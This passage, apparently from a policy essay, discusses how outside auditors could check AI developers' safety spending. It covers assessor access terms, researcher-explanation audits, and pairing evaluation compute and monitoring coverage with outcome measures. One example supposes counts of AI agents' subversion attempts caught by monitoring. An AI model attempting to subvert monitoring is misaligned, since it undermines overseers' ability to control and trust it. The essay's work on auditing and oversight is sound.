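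OpenAI has begun to give access to outsiders who might be able to do this. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four assessors, who can use some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman pledged. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, not budgets.

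The terms for one of them, Apollo Research, suggest that a compute audit would have trouble reporting what the compute was used for. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An auditor can read in a log that a job used 1,000 chips for a week, but may have to ask the researchers why they ran it. Apollo is at least allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

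Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit that might help separate real safety projects from relabelled ones. An independent auditor picks a piece of research and questions the people responsible, who have to explain it without help from AI. The audit is meant to check that people still understand what their AI agents produce, but a team that relabelled its work as "safety" just for the report would probably also struggle to explain what danger the project addresses.

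Finally, a rule could pair each line with completed work, as California does for its utilities. An invented developer's evaluations might look like this:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for evaluations | 3 units | 6 units |
| Evaluations planned before release | 40 | 40 |
| Evaluations completed before release | 40 | 25 |

The developer doubled its testing compute but finished 15 fewer tests, so compute per test more than tripled. A reader who saw only the compute figure would think that testing had doubled. There may be a good reason for the increase per test, such as more capable models that need longer tests, but the developer now has to give it.

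Monitoring coverage can be paired with incident counts in the same way. Suppose a developer finds 10 subversion attempts while monitoring 20 percent of its agents' sessions, and 20 attempts the next year while monitoring 60 percent. If it picks sessions at random and the total number of sessions stays the same, the rate of attempts per session has fallen by a third even though the count has doubled.

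Alignment research is the hardest spending item to pair with a measure of results, because a failed experiment can be valuable and researchers can raise their paper count by splitting one paper into three. A developer could instead report how much compute its safety researchers requested and how much they received, which would have exposed OpenAI's refusals of such requests early on. Managers could keep the share granted high by discouraging requests, so an auditor would need to ask the researchers what they had given up asking for.
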